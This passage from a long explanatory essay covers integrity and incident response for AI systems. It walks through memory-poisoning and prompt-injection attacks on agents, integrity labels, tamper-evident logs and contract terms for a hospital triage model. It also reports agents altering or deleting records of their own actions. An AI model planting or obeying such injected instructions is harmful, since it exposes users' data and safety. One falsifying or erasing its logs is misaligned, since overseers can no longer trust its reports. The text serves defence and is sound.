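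The argument is therefore sound as long as its conclusion is qualified with "partly". Provenance also helps when prevention fails. If somebody later discovers a poisoned source, a developer with good records can find out within hours which models were trained on it and which checkpoint came before it, while a developer without them may have to suspect every model.

### Agents that remember false information

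*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that an ordinary user can poison an agent's memory by sending requests, with no access to the storage. The agents in the study keep records of past requests and the reasoning that followed. For each new request, the agent retrieves the most similar records and uses them as examples.

The attacker's requests lead the agent to write false reasoning into its own memory, for example that patient A's data is now filed under patient B. If someone later asks for patient A's prescription, the agent may retrieve this record and return patient B's prescription instead.

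Dong and colleagues tested a shopping agent, an agent that answers general questions, and a medical agent on two hospital databases. On average, 98.2% of attempts to plant a record succeeded, and 76.8% of attacks later produced the false reasoning the attacker wanted. These rates depend on all users sharing one memory, so an agent with separate memories would be safe unless the attacker took over the victim's account. They also depend on the agents using feedback from users to decide which records to keep, so an attacker could approve their own.

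The agents ran on GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which newer models have overtaken, so the percentages are a poor guide to current agents. A better model might notice more often that a record makes no sense, but it would still have no reliable way to check a plausible claim about where a hospital files its data.

The stored records would pass an integrity check, because the agent's approved program wrote each one. In Clark and Wilson's terms, the procedure was certified to write to the memory but neither turned outside input into a valid item nor rejected it.

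Prompt injection, for example through a web page or an email, uses the same weakness without needing the memory. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 98 sources on attacks against agents, and more of them covered prompt injection and similar hijacking than any other class of attack. The paper also points out that an attack can be planted at one time and activated at another. An investigator who reads only the log of the session in which the harm occurred may therefore miss the attack.

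Many defences have been proposed, but there is little evidence about most of them. The review identified 660 pairings in which a source proposed a specific safeguard against a specific attack. Researchers had directly tested only 278 (42%) of these, and strong protection was uncommon.

### Labels that limit what untrusted text can do

An operator can also limit the damage from untrusted text without having to recognise an attack. Software around the agent attaches an integrity label to every piece of text according to its source. The user's own instructions get a high label, and web pages, incoming emails and other users' memory records get a low one. If an action a depends on the texts t₁ to tₙ, it takes the lowest of their labels:

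il(a) = min(il(t₁), …, il(tₙ))

The software allows the action only if il(a) is at least as high as the level the tool requires. This is Biba's low-water mark policy applied to an agent. The check runs outside the model, so a web page that persuades the model to attempt the action still can't bypass it.

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise an invoice that arrived by email and then pay it. The agent can show the summary, which requires only a low label. A payment requires a high label, and the account number has a low one because it came from the email. The software therefore stops the payment or asks the user to confirm the number, whether the invoice is genuine or forged.

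The simplest version labels the whole session, so reading a single email locks the agent out of its privileged tools until it restarts. Biba found this drawback in 1977. A more practical version labels each value separately and fixes the sequence of steps before the agent reads anything untrusted. Even after reading a stranger's email, the agent could then send a message dictated by the user to an address the user supplied. The email could supply text for a summary but couldn't add a step to the sequence.

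How much less useful the agent becomes depends on how often outside text has a legitimate reason to determine a privileged action. Suppose an agent performs 1,000 tasks a day and uses a privileged tool after reading untrusted text in 200 of them. With one label for the whole session, the software would interrupt all 200. With separate labels, it would interrupt only the tasks where the critical value came from the untrusted text, perhaps 50. An operator can measure the real numbers before blocking anything by running the agent for a week while the software only records what it would have stopped.

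The drawback is greater for a shared memory. If records from other users have a low label, they can't influence privileged actions, which would stop the attack on the patient's prescription. But this would also limit learning from other users' tasks, which was the reason for sharing the memory. The operator could have a reviewer promote useful records to a higher label, but this takes staff time and makes the reviewer a target.

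Labels also limit some backdoors in the model. If the trigger phrase arrives in a web page, any action that depends on the page gets a low label, and the software blocks the action if it requires privileges, even if nobody has detected the backdoor. Labels don't help if the trigger is in the user's own request or is something like the date, because all the text the action depends on then has a high label. They also don't stop a backdoored model from giving the user a wrong answer, since showing text needs no privilege.

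## From an alarm to an established violation

A failed integrity check produces an alarm, such as a report that a digest doesn't match or that the software has blocked an agent's payment. Somebody then has to find out what happened. People often confuse four claims at this point, each of which needs different evidence: that something changed, that the change was unauthorised, that it was deliberate, and that a particular party did it.

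| Claim | Evidence it needs | What could make it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Something changed | A trustworthy copy or digest of the earlier state | The reference value was out of date |
| The change was unauthorised | The rule in force and a complete record of approvals | Somebody approved the change, but the record is missing |
| It was deliberate | Signs of purpose, such as preparation or concealment | A mistake or a faulty program had the same effect |
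| A particular party did it | Records that tie the change to one person or program and that the suspect can't edit | Several people used the account, or somebody stole the password |

The evidence about a violation can be uneven, as it was when Grok's system prompt was changed in May 2025. Newsday (2025) reports that the computer scientist Jen Golbeck sent Grok a photo from a dog show and got an answer about "white genocide". Chatbots usually vary their answers, but Grok kept making nearly identical points, so she concluded that somebody had hard-coded them. xAI's admission confirmed that the prompt had changed, but outsiders have only the company's word that the change was unauthorised, and they never learned who made it. The editor apparently meant to influence Grok's answers on a political topic, but Golbeck thought a mistake had made the remarks appear far more often than intended, so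 the editor may have changed the prompt deliberately without intending the full effect.

### When a missing approval proves a violation

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes an invented case in which a firm's agent emails a document to a press address. The firm's policy requires a signed-in person to approve the recipient and the exact attachment beforehand, through a separate authorisation server. The mail gateway logged the delivery. The agent's own log contains a confirmation clicked in the chat window, but the authorisation server's log contains no approval. If the server's log is complete for that period, the email violated the policy. The entry in the agent's log shows only that the chat software recorded a confirmation under a user's account, and none of the records show what that user understood or intended.

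For another email in the same case, the firm lost the server's log for the relevant hour while moving its storage. Zhao calls this email undecidable, because the approval may have existed and disappeared with the log. Losing the log is a different fault, which an investigator should report separately.

One unapproved email disproves the claim that a person approved every email in March. To support it, the firm needs a record of every email, taken from a source the agent doesn't control, and an approval for each email.

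### How often an alarm is right

A statistical monitor can be very accurate and still be wrong in most of its alarms. Suppose a monitor catches 99% of violations and raises a false alarm on 1% of normal cases, and one case in 10,000 is a violation. With V for a violation, N for a normal case and A for an alarm, Bayes' theorem gives

P(V | A) = P(V) P(A | V) / [P(V) P(A | V) + P(N) P(A | N)]

= (0.0001 × 0.99) / (0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.9999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.0098

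In a million cases there are 100 violations, and the monitor detects 99 of them. It also raises 9,999 false alarms on the 999,900 normal cases. About 1% of its alarms are therefore correct.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) uses the same numbers for a medical test, then applies the reasoning to computer intrusions. Axelsson imagined a small network that produces a million log records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate as low as one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be right. With 100 false alarms a day, only about 2% would be right, and Axelsson expected that nobody would bother to respond. His intrusion figures were assumptions, but the conclusion holds whenever violations are rare.

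A second check helps a lot if its errors are independent of the first monitor's. In the example with one violation in 10,000 cases, an alarm from a second monitor of the same quality raises the probability of a violation from about 1% to about 50%, and an alarm from a third raises it to about 99%. But two monitors that use the same faulty log will make the same mistakes, so their agreement adds little. A customer whose statistical test suggests that a supplier has substituted a model should therefore check a different kind of evidence, such as the supplier's deployment records.

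An exact check, such as a digest comparison, almost never raises a false alarm when it only has to show that something changed. But the base rate of violations matters when the question is whether the change was authorised. Suppose a company makes 2,000 approved changes to its configuration files in a year, and its staff forget to update the manifest after 1% of them. That produces 20 harmless mismatches. If an intruder also changes one file, only one of the 21 mismatches is a violation, although all 21 correctly show a change. A mismatch also doesn't show intent. Updating the manifest automatically after each approval would reduce the number of harmless mismatches, but a better hash function would not.

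### Event logs that show tampering

To find out who approved a change and when, an investigator needs a log that the suspect could not have edited unnoticed. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what agents may do, uses a hash chain like the one Guan proposes for streamed answers. The log stores the i-th entry, eᵢ, with the hash

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ i ‖ eᵢ)

Suppose a log has 500 entries and an intruder edits entry 200. The entry's hash no longer matches its content. If the intruder corrects that hash, entry 201 no longer matches it, and so on to the end. But someone who can write to the whole log can recalculate all 301 hashes, and the chain will verify again. Only a copy of the final hash, h₅₀₀, stored elsewhere before the edit would reveal the change.

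The operator should therefore regularly send the latest hash to a place the intruder can't reach, such as a customer's server or a public log built on a hash tree. If the operator sends it every hour, an intruder can rewrite at most the last hour of entries unnoticed. The chain in *aiAuthZ* covers digests of sensitive content instead of the content itself, so the operator can erase personal data after the retention period and the chain can still be verified.

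Another method protects earlier entries even if an intruder takes over the logging computer. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces it to Schneier and Kelsey. The logger authenticates each entry with a new key, calculated from the previous one as kᵢ₊₁ = H(kᵢ), and then erases the old key. An intruder who arrives at entry 300 finds k₃₀₀ but can't calculate k₂₉₉ from it, so any change to the first 299 entries will show. The intruder can still forge entries from 300 onwards.

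Keeping records in separate custody matters as much as the cryptography. Brömme (2026), in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, points out that an append-only log inside the operator's own systems still requires trust in the operator, including the operator's agents. In one 2026 incident, investigators documented AI agents trying to edit or delete transcripts of their own actions. A hash deposited with an outside party shows that a record existed in exactly this form by the time of the deposit. It doesn't show who wrote the record, whether anyone authorised the recorded action, or whether the record is true.

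After an alarm, investigators have to protect their own copies as well. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the US standards agency's guide, recommends preserving the integrity and provenance of both the data collected and the record of what investigators did. According to the guide, formal chain-of-custody procedures aren't necessary for every incident, since most malware cases never reach a court. A basic custody record takes little effort. It lists each file's digest, who collected the file and when, and everyone who has held it since.

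### What a valid log can leave out

A hash chain cannot reveal an event that nobody recorded, or show that an entry was true when the logger wrote it. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this by adding a hash chain to the log of aider, a coding agent, and making aider falsify the log while it was running. Aider left out the model's reply in 14 runs and added a sentence that the model had never produced in 14 others, but the chain passed verification in all 28.

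Records can also lose content without an attack. SWE-agent, another widely used coding agent, accepts one tool call per turn. If the model sends several, the program rejects the reply and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. This fault or a similar one affected 19 of 28 unmodified runs with one model, and each record looked complete.

Reading a log carefully is a poor substitute for checking it against a second record. Dai and colleagues changed one item in each of 115 logs. One AI examiner flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the originals, while panels of three people flagged 37% and 10%.

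The researchers got much better results from a separate program that recorded all traffic between the agent's software and the model, and every process started on the computer. They compared this record with the agent's log. Items found only in the record had been omitted from the log, and items found only in the log had been invented or altered. With rules fixed in advance, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations. The check for invented items flagged none of 84 unaltered logs. The check for omissions flagged 15 of them, all because SWE-agent had in fact dropped tool calls.

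This is strong evidence for keeping a second record, although zero false alarms in 84 logs is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3.5%. If only one log in 10,000 were altered, a false alarm rate of 3.5% would make nearly all alarms false. The method also depends on an honest operator, because a dishonest one could rewrite the ledger. For one set of runs, the researchers obtained the model provider's own copies of all 708 model calls, and every one matched the ledger exactly. A customer in a dispute with an operator should ask the provider for such copies.

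### Records an investigator needs

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists the information that helps to explain an agent's failure. The table combines the main items with the approval records that Zhao's case required.

| Record | What it helps to find out |
|---|---|
| Exact model version, settings and change log | Whether a recent update caused the behaviour, and how to reproduce it |
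| System prompt and user's prompt | What the operator and the user told the agent to do |
| Retrieved web pages, emails and memory entries | Whether outside text contained false information or hidden instructions |
| The model's written reasoning and its answers | Where the agent went wrong, although written reasoning doesn't always match the real process |
| Tool calls with arguments, results and tool versions | What the agent actually did |
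| Approvals, with the person, time and exact action | Whether somebody authorised that action |
| Timestamps, user and session identifiers | The order of events and whose session they belonged to |

A log has to record more than the name of the tool an agent called. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) separates four causes of an incident: a tool that malfunctioned, the wrong choice of tool, wrong arguments, and a wrong sequence of calls. If an agent deletes the wrong folder, the log has to contain both the folder the agent named and the folder the tool deleted, so that people can tell whether to repair the tool or the agent.

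Public information is often not enough for this work. In 2025, researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot reveal confidential data. Ezell and colleagues could describe the likely causes, but the public advisories were not detailed enough to show why the agent had complied.

Keeping complete records conflicts with privacy. In 2025, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after a detected violation of its usage policies. Approved customers could arrange for it to store nothing. If an attacker plants a false memory that causes harm six weeks later, a 30-day log will no longer show where the memory came from. Ezell and colleagues suggest a default period that developers extend after an incident, and longer storage for agents with risky tasks or tools, such as agents that can make purchases. An organisation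 can publish a redacted report and give the full logs only to investigators.

### Three faults without an attacker

In August and September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded the answers of its Claude models. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) gives these details:

| Fault | Began | Fixed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | 5 August | 4 September, on all platforms by 18 September | 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4 at first, 16% in the worst hour |
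| A wrong server setting | 25 August | 2 September | Occasional Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and syntax errors in code |
| A compiler bug | 25 or 26 August | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 | The model sometimes could not choose the most probable next token |

The routing fault went unfixed for a month, and it lasted about six weeks on the last platform to be fixed. It became much worse on 29 August, when a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic sent more requests to the wrong servers. About 30% of people who used the coding tool Claude Code during the period had at least one message misrouted. Some had many, because a user's later requests tended to go to the same server.

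Users noticed the problem in early August, but their complaints looked like normal variation, and Anthropic opened an investigation only late that month. Its evaluations didn't show the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A benchmark can also easily miss such a fault when it affects few requests. Suppose a model normally answers 80% of 1,000 questions correctly, 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server, and half of the correct answers there become wrong. The score falls by 0.3 points to 79.7%, but chance alone typically moves it by 1.3 points. If 16% of requests were misrouted, the score would fall to 73.6%, which is easy to see if the test uses the servers that customers use.

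The overlapping faults also produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports didn't suggest a single cause. Privacy controls kept engineers from reading most of the conversations in which the faults occurred. The compiler bug was especially hard to find. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the bug until engineers removed it, believing they had fixed the underlying problem. The same prompt could then work once and fail the next time, and switching on debugging tools could change the result.

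Nothing in this account suggests that the weights changed, so a digest of them would have matched throughout. Anthropic's engineers had deliberately deployed the changes that caused the faults, but nobody had approved the effects. This counts as an integrity violation if the approval required the answers to stay as good as before, but not if it covered only the new code. Detection took weeks even though nobody was trying to hide anything. An attacker who carefully chose which 0.8% of answers to alter could probably go unnoticed for longer.

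Afterwards, Anthropic added tests for unexpected characters and replaced the approximate calculation that had triggered the compiler bug with an exact one. It also promised more sensitive evaluations, continuous testing on the systems that serve customers, and better tools for investigating complaints without compromising privacy.

These measures did not prevent a similar episode in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three more changes that made its coding tool worse. Two were approved decisions to lower the default level of reasoning (4 March to 7 April) and to instruct the model to write shorter answers (16 to 20 April). The third was a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning (26 March to 10 April). Internal evaluations again missed the problems at first, but a broader set later showed that the instruction had lowered one score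 by 3%.

Records held by customers helped in this case. InfoQ (2026) reports that a user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 of the tool's session files, containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had begun to do less research before editing code. The symptoms she reported closely matched the causes Anthropic named, though Anthropic's account didn't confirm all her claims. Without session files, a customer would have had only an impression that the tool had got worse.

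### Grading a finding before it is certain

Waiting for certainty and reacting to every alarm can both be expensive. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* says that most signals are false, so acting on all of them costs too much, but ignoring them makes the detector useless. Nelson and colleagues advise organisations to declare an incident on the basis of its "known and assumed characteristics", and to set priorities by factors such as the importance of the affected system, the likely damage and how easily the system can recover.

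A finding therefore needs separate grades for confidence and severity. If an organisation combined them in one score, a remote chance of a disaster could look the same as a confirmed spelling mistake. Three grades of confidence are probably enough:

- Suspected: one statistical alarm or a few complaints. Staff save the logs and run an independent check.
- Probable: independent checks agree, or a file has changed and nobody has yet found an approval. Staff pause the affected function if the possible damage is serious.
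- Established: an exact comparison shows the change, and a complete record contains no approval. Staff restore the approved version and trace everything that depended on the altered one.

Each of the four claims should get its own grade. A report might state that a change to a prompt is established, that its lack of authorisation is probable, and that there is no evidence yet about intent or the person responsible. Staff can then restore the old prompt without accusing anyone.

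Severity determines how much confidence an action requires. If p is the probability of a violation, L the loss that a response would prevent and C the cost of the response, acting is worthwhile on average when

p × L > C

Suppose pausing an agent's payments costs $2,000 and would prevent a loss of $500,000 if the alarm is right. The pause is worthwhile if the alarm has more than a 0.4% chance of being right, so an alarm that is right 1% of the time justifies it. Dismissing an employee on the same evidence would be wrong 99 times out of 100, and the harm would be hard to undo.

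In September 2025, Anthropic acted on evidence that differed in strength across three models. It had confirmed the compiler bug on Haiku 3.5, had user reports from Opus 3 that were consistent with it, and could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4. It reversed the change on all three because leaving a real fault in place would have done more harm than an unnecessary reversal. Anthropic's incident page, *Model output quality* (2025), also progressed in stages, from "investigating" to identified causes on 12 September and to "resolved" on 17 September.

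Reversing a change can destroy evidence, especially evidence that exists only in a server's memory. Nelson and colleagues note the conflict between recovering quickly and investigating thoroughly. If the danger allows a few minutes' delay, staff should first copy the altered files, the logs and the contents of memory, and store the digests of those copies with someone outside the team under investigation.

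## Why and how to agree a response in advance

Staff who have graded a finding may still be unable to act on it by themselves. Suppose a hospital's emergency department uses a triage model, which suggests how urgently each new patient needs a doctor. One company developed and signed the model, and a cloud host runs it. Every hour the host compares the weights in the server's memory with the signed manifest. The 01:00 check passes, but at 02:00 the digests don't match.

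The cause could be a failing memory chip, an update that somebody forgot to enter in the manifest, or an intruder. The host can stop the server but doesn't know which changes the developer approved, and the developer can't see the server. The hospital knows which patients the model has assessed but doesn't yet know that anything is wrong.

The argument for agreeing on a response before such a night runs as follows:

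1. Delay after a violation is costly.
2. Once a violation has happened, the interests of supplier and customer diverge.
3. Each side holds something the other needs, such as logs, keys or an earlier version of the model.
4. People can describe the relevant events before they happen.
5. Supplier and customer should therefore agree beforehand what each of them will do.

### Testing the argument

The harm from a delayed response depends on what the model does. Suppose eight patients an hour arrive at night, and the altered model rates 5% of them as less urgent than they are. If the nurses stop using it at 02:15, it has assessed at most 10 patients since the last good check and underrated 0.5 of them on average. If they stop at 09:30, it has assessed 68 and underrated 3 or 4. Stopping for a false alarm does much less harm. If triage by hand takes three extra minutes per patient, the department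 loses 24 minutes of nursing time an hour. If the model drafts the hospital's newsletter, the host could wait until Monday to respond.

Waiting for a clearer picture is also risky. Nelson and colleagues note that the signs of an incident may be more obvious later in an attack, but its impact and scope may be much larger by then.

All three parties have reason to accept fair rules before anything goes wrong, because they all want the model to work and none of them knows who will be at fault. After a failure at 02:00, the host would prefer not to admit a fault, the developer wants to show that its file was good when it left, and the hospital wants every log it can get. The Coalition for Secure AI writes on its blog that after an AI system causes harm, "the finger-pointing starts almost immediately". This is an industry group's impression, not a measurement, but it seems plausible.

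Hosts and their customers share some interests. A host that hides faults may lose customers, and Anthropic published detailed accounts of its own faults in 2025 and 2026. But a company that publishes voluntarily chooses when to publish and what to leave out. Agreeing a response in advance doesn't guarantee fair terms, because a small hospital may have to accept a large host's standard contract.

Each party in the example does depend on the others:

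| Party | What it holds | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Patient records, the model's past recommendations, nurses who can triage by hand | Prompt notice and a model it can rely on |
| Host | Server logs, the contents of memory, the ability to stop the server | The developer's record of approved changes |
| Developer | Approval records, the signing key, earlier releases, test cases | The altered weights and the host's logs |

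This dependence gives everyone a reason to cooperate, but also something to bargain with. The host could refuse to hand over its logs until the hospital gives up any claim for damages. A hospital that runs an openly published model on its own servers and has kept a signed copy can restore the service without asking anyone, so it needs much less of an agreement. Other customers can reduce their dependence by keeping their own copies of logs and requiring the host to store the last approved release.

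People can describe only some of the events in advance. They can easily describe a digest mismatch, a missing signature or a failed attestation. A gradual decline in answer quality needs a test and a threshold, which the parties can also agree on. But the Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) lists incidents in which an agent takes "unexpected actions", and nobody can write a complete list of those.

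The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that develop advanced models, advises organisations to define incident reporting precisely. For a contract, this means choosing a trigger event that the people on duty can recognise. A trigger event is the observable fact that starts a party's duty to respond. A good example is "the digest of the weights in memory differs from the one in the manifest". If the contract said "an unauthorised change" instead, the host would have no duty to act until somebody found out whether the change was authorised, which could take days.

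The argument for agreeing a response in advance is therefore strong when a service can do harm every hour, no party can restore it alone, and its checks are exact. The triage model meets all three conditions.

### The parts of a response clause

Published guidance for incident responders covers most of what the parties have to decide. According to Nelson and colleagues, a contract with a service provider should clearly define each side's responsibilities, the flow of information and the provider's authority to act for the customer. It should also cover restrictions, such as whether the provider may immediately deactivate a service to contain an incident. They refer readers to CISA's playbooks for US federal agencies for step-by-step procedures. The Coalition for Secure AI adds decisions specific to AI, such as who may put new weights into service and how soon a supplier must disclose a breach.

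The hospital, the host and the developer could turn this advice into the following terms:

| Part | Agreed term |
|---|---|
| Trigger event | The digest of the weights in memory differs from the one in the current manifest, or an hourly check doesn't run |
| Confidence level | One mismatch makes a change suspected; a second, found by a separate program, establishes it |
| Time limits | Second check within 5 minutes of the first alarm, phone calls within 10, suspension within 15 |
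| People to notify | The hospital's duty manager and the developer's on-call engineer, each with a deputy |
| Evidence | The host copies the memory, files and logs, keeps them for a year, and sends their digests to the other two |
| Containment | The host stops sending requests to the server and revokes any keys stored on it, and the nurses triage by hand |
| Return to a known good version | The host loads the last approved release on a different server |
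| Re-verification | The host checks the signature and version, and the hospital runs 50 past cases |
| Payment | $2,000 for each hour by which the host's notice is late, for up to 48 hours |
| Resuming service | All checks have succeeded and the duty manager approves |

The time limits run from the alarm, not from when the host "becomes aware" of it, because a host could otherwise gain time by not reading its alerts. A missed check is also a trigger event, because an intruder might switch off the monitor before touching the model.

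Somebody also needs clear authority to stop the service. In the Coalition for Secure AI's sample chart, the incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline, engineers do the work, legal staff give advice, and communications staff are informed. The chart covers a single organisation. With three organisations, there could be three incident commanders, so the contract has to name one person whose decision counts. The hospital's duty manager is the best choice, because she knows how busy the department is and whether there are enough nurses to manage without the model. The lawyers can give their advice when they draft the contract, because it would be much harder to reach one at 02:10.

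The framework makes the organisation that uses the AI responsible for detecting incidents and the provider responsible for securing the infrastructure. This works for prompt injection, which the hospital may see in its own records, but not for altered weights in memory that only the host can read. The contract therefore has to require the host to check for such changes as well as report them.

The framework recommends making forensic copies, including of the weights, before containing the incident. But copying a large server's memory takes time, and patients keep arriving. The host can contain the incident and preserve the evidence by cutting the server off from requests and the network while leaving it switched on. The model then can't affect anyone, and the server's memory can still be copied.

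Replacing a password that was stored on the affected server does little harm, but if the developer revoked its signing key, every hospital that uses the model might have to stop loading it. The developer should revoke the key only if there is evidence that somebody stole it, and should have a replacement ready.

An earlier version may be compromised or out of date. Nelson and colleagues advise checking backups for signs of compromise before using them, and checking the restored system before returning it to service. The host should also confirm that the hospital approved this version for its current forms and procedures. A model built for last year's intake form could be authentic and still give bad advice.

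They also advise fixing the root cause before a restored system returns to production, but investigators sometimes never find it. If the contract made this an absolute condition, the service might never reopen. In that case, the parties could agree to use different hardware, replace passwords and keys, and run checks every five minutes instead of every hour for the next month.

### The hospital's night, with and without an agreement

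With these terms in place, the night could go like this:

| Time | Who | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 02:00 | Host's monitoring program | Reports the mismatch, pages the on-duty engineer and marks the model's advice as unverified on the nurses' screens |
| 02:05 | Host's engineer | Repeats the check with a separate program and gets the same result |
| 02:10 | Host's engineer | Phones the hospital's duty manager and the developer's on-call engineer |
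| 02:15 | Duty manager | Confirms the suspension; the nurses start to triage by hand |
| 02:45 | Host's engineer | Finishes copying the memory, files and logs, and sends out the digests |
| 03:00 | Developer's engineer | Searches the approval records and finds no approved change |
| 04:00 | Host's engineer | Loads the last approved release on another server and checks it |
| 04:30 | Hospital's IT staff | Run 50 past cases and compare the results with the recorded ones |
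| 05:00 | Duty manager | Approves a restart, with a nurse confirming each recommendation for the next 24 hours |
| By 08:00 | Hospital's doctors | Review the patients the model assessed between 01:00 and 02:15 |
| Within two weeks | All three | Review the incident and correct the agreement |

The review of patients is short because hourly checks limit it to about 10 people, whereas with daily checks it could have covered more than 100. The final review follows the Coalition for Secure AI's recommendation to meet within one to two weeks of resolving an incident.

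A restart at 05:00 is realistic if the cause was a failing memory chip, but would be reckless if an intruder still has access to the host's systems. Nelson and colleagues write that recovery now often takes weeks or months, and that after a sophisticated attack an organisation may have to replace the hardware. The hospital therefore also needs a plan for a long outage. If 20 patients an hour arrive during the day, manual triage requires one additional nurse.

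Without an agreement, the same alarm may arrive in a queue of routine tickets. The host's engineer has seen mismatches before, mostly caused by outdated manifests, so he restarts the server. The weights load again from disk and the next check succeeds, but the restart has erased the only copy of the altered weights. If an intruder altered them, nobody will find out what changed or whether the 10 patients received bad advice.

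A more careful engineer might want to suspend the service but not know whether he is allowed to. Suppose the host has promised 99.9% availability, which permits 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. Suspending the model from 02:15 to 05:00 would add 165 minutes of downtime, so the safe choice would break the contract. The only hospital contact in his files is the purchasing department, which opens at 09:00. By 09:30 the nurses have stopped using the model, and lawyers are discussing who may see the logs.

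With an agreement, the outcome depends less on who happens to be working at the time. Without one, an experienced engineer might still find the right phone number and persuade a night manager to act. But any availability promise in the contract has to exclude agreed suspensions, or the two terms will conflict.

### Can a contract foresee enough?

Nelson and colleagues concede that it is impossible to write detailed procedures for every situation. They recommend writing them for the most common types of incident and for important tasks that may be urgent in an emergency. A contract can likewise set exact terms for a digest mismatch and a general rule for everything else.

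Under the general rule, the parties agree who decides instead of trying to predict what will happen. For example, the duty manager may suspend the model for four hours if she has any reasonable doubt about its integrity. The host must preserve its records during that time, and all three parties must join a call within the first hour. This would cover an attack that nobody foresaw when they signed. The parties could extend the suspension if the evidence justified it.

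Someone still has to notice a problem before a rule like this can help. If the developer had unknowingly signed a backdoor, it would cause no trigger event, and the duty manager would have no reason for doubt.

The people involved also have to know what was agreed. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends discussing hypothetical incidents every quarter, and testing containment and recovery separately. The hospital has a particular reason to practise, because nurses who have relied on a model for two years may be slow at triage without it.

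### Does early notice create too much noise?

Early notice could exhaust the people who receive it if too many of the alarms are false. Suppose the host added a statistical monitor that checks the model's answers every hour and raises a false alarm in 1% of checks. Over a year, it would make 8,760 checks and raise about 88 false alarms, or one every four days. A duty manager who got that many pointless calls at night would soon stop suspending the model.

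The host can send different kinds of notice depending on how confident it is that something is wrong. It could post a single statistical alarm on a status page that the hospital's software reads. It would phone only if a second test, with independent errors and the same false-alarm rate, also raised an alarm. Both tests would raise false alarms together about once a year. The host can phone sooner after a confirmed digest mismatch, because such a mismatch is very rarely a false alarm.

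Withholding all early alarms from customers would waste useful information. Nelson and colleagues point out that a provider may detect malicious activity before any single customer does, because it can compare events across all of its customers. If the host finds the same mismatch at a second hospital, a failing memory chip becomes a much less likely explanation. The contract should therefore let the host share incident information with its other customers after removing anything that identifies the hospital or its patients. A strict confidentiality clause could unintentionally prevent this.

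### Does liability discourage suppliers from looking?

A supplier that has to pay for every violation it finds could save money by looking less often. Suppose the host pays an amount F if it finds and reports a violation promptly. If it doesn't look, the violation comes to light some other way with probability e, and the host then pays a larger amount G. Leaving aside the cost of the checks, it pays the host to look only if

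F < e × G

If F and G are both $100,000 and one in five undetected violations is later discovered, a violation that the host reports costs it $100,000. One it doesn't look for costs $20,000 on average, so the host has a financial reason to know as little as possible about violations.

The parties can change each of the three quantities. Protection for prompt disclosure reduces F. If the host owes only $10,000 when it reports within 10 minutes, looking becomes the cheaper choice. Raising G could have the same effect, but G would have to exceed $500,000, and a court might refuse to enforce a sum that large.

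Audit rights raise e. The hospital, or an auditor who works for several hospitals, could compare the host's record of hourly checks with copies of the results that the monitoring program sent elsewhere at the time. The auditor could also load an altered model on a spare server, with the permission of the host's management but without telling the night staff, and time how long the phone call takes. This would test every step from the monitor to the phone number. The contract can also require the hourly check itself, so that the host owes money for skipping one even if nothing was wrong.

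Protection for disclosure should reduce what the host owes the hospital for the violation, but it shouldn't cover a change the host made deliberately. It also can't normally take away the rights of an injured patient or the powers of a regulator, because neither has signed the contract. A host that fears a patient's lawsuit more than the hospital's claim will therefore still have some reason not to look for violations, which no contract between the host and the hospital can completely remove.

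### Can an attacker cause the shutdown?

An automatic shutdown makes it easy for an attacker to stop the service, because a single flipped bit causes a mismatch. If every mismatch stopped triage in a hundred hospitals, an attacker could stop it by damaging the model slightly, without controlling it. An attacker might also trigger a shutdown so that the host loads an older version with a known security flaw.

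The response should therefore begin with steps that do little harm if the alarm is false. In the example, the monitoring program only marks the advice as unverified and calls a person. The engineer and the duty manager then decide about the suspension. Nelson and colleagues likewise suggest automating some containment actions and authorising providers to take some automatically, but recommend that staff always be able to choose actions by hand. If the host keeps a second server whose weights pass the check, it can move the hospital's requests there, so that the attacker achieves little. The host should first confirm that the two servers don't share the suspected weakness.

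Human confirmation can fail because the duty manager may be handling an emergency and not answer the phone, so the parties have to choose what happens if nobody has decided by 02:15. For this hospital, automatic suspension is the better default, since the nurses can triage by hand and a wrong recommendation could kill someone. A hospital that no longer has enough trained nurses should instead keep the model running with a warning, at least until a manager answers.

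An impostor could also phone the duty manager, claim to work for the host, and persuade her to switch off a model that has nothing wrong with it. She should call back on a number listed in the contract, or her software should require a signed message.

Graded responses make a false alarm less useful to an attacker but let a real violation continue for longer. In this example, the extra time is 15 minutes, or two patients. The parties can use the hospital's own figures to judge whether that is acceptable before they sign.

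### How large an agreed payment can be

Many contracts fix in advance what a party will owe for a breach, so that the customer doesn't have to prove its loss, which can be very difficult. Without an agreed sum, the hospital would have to show that a particular patient waited longer because of the altered weights and that the wait made the patient's condition worse. But courts in many countries limit agreed damages.

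The UK Supreme Court set English law's current test for penalty clauses in *Cavendish Square Holding BV v Talal El Makdessi* (2015). A clause is an unenforceable penalty if it imposes a burden "out of all proportion to any legitimate interest of the innocent party" in having the main duty performed. That interest may go beyond compensation, but it does not include simply punishing the other side.

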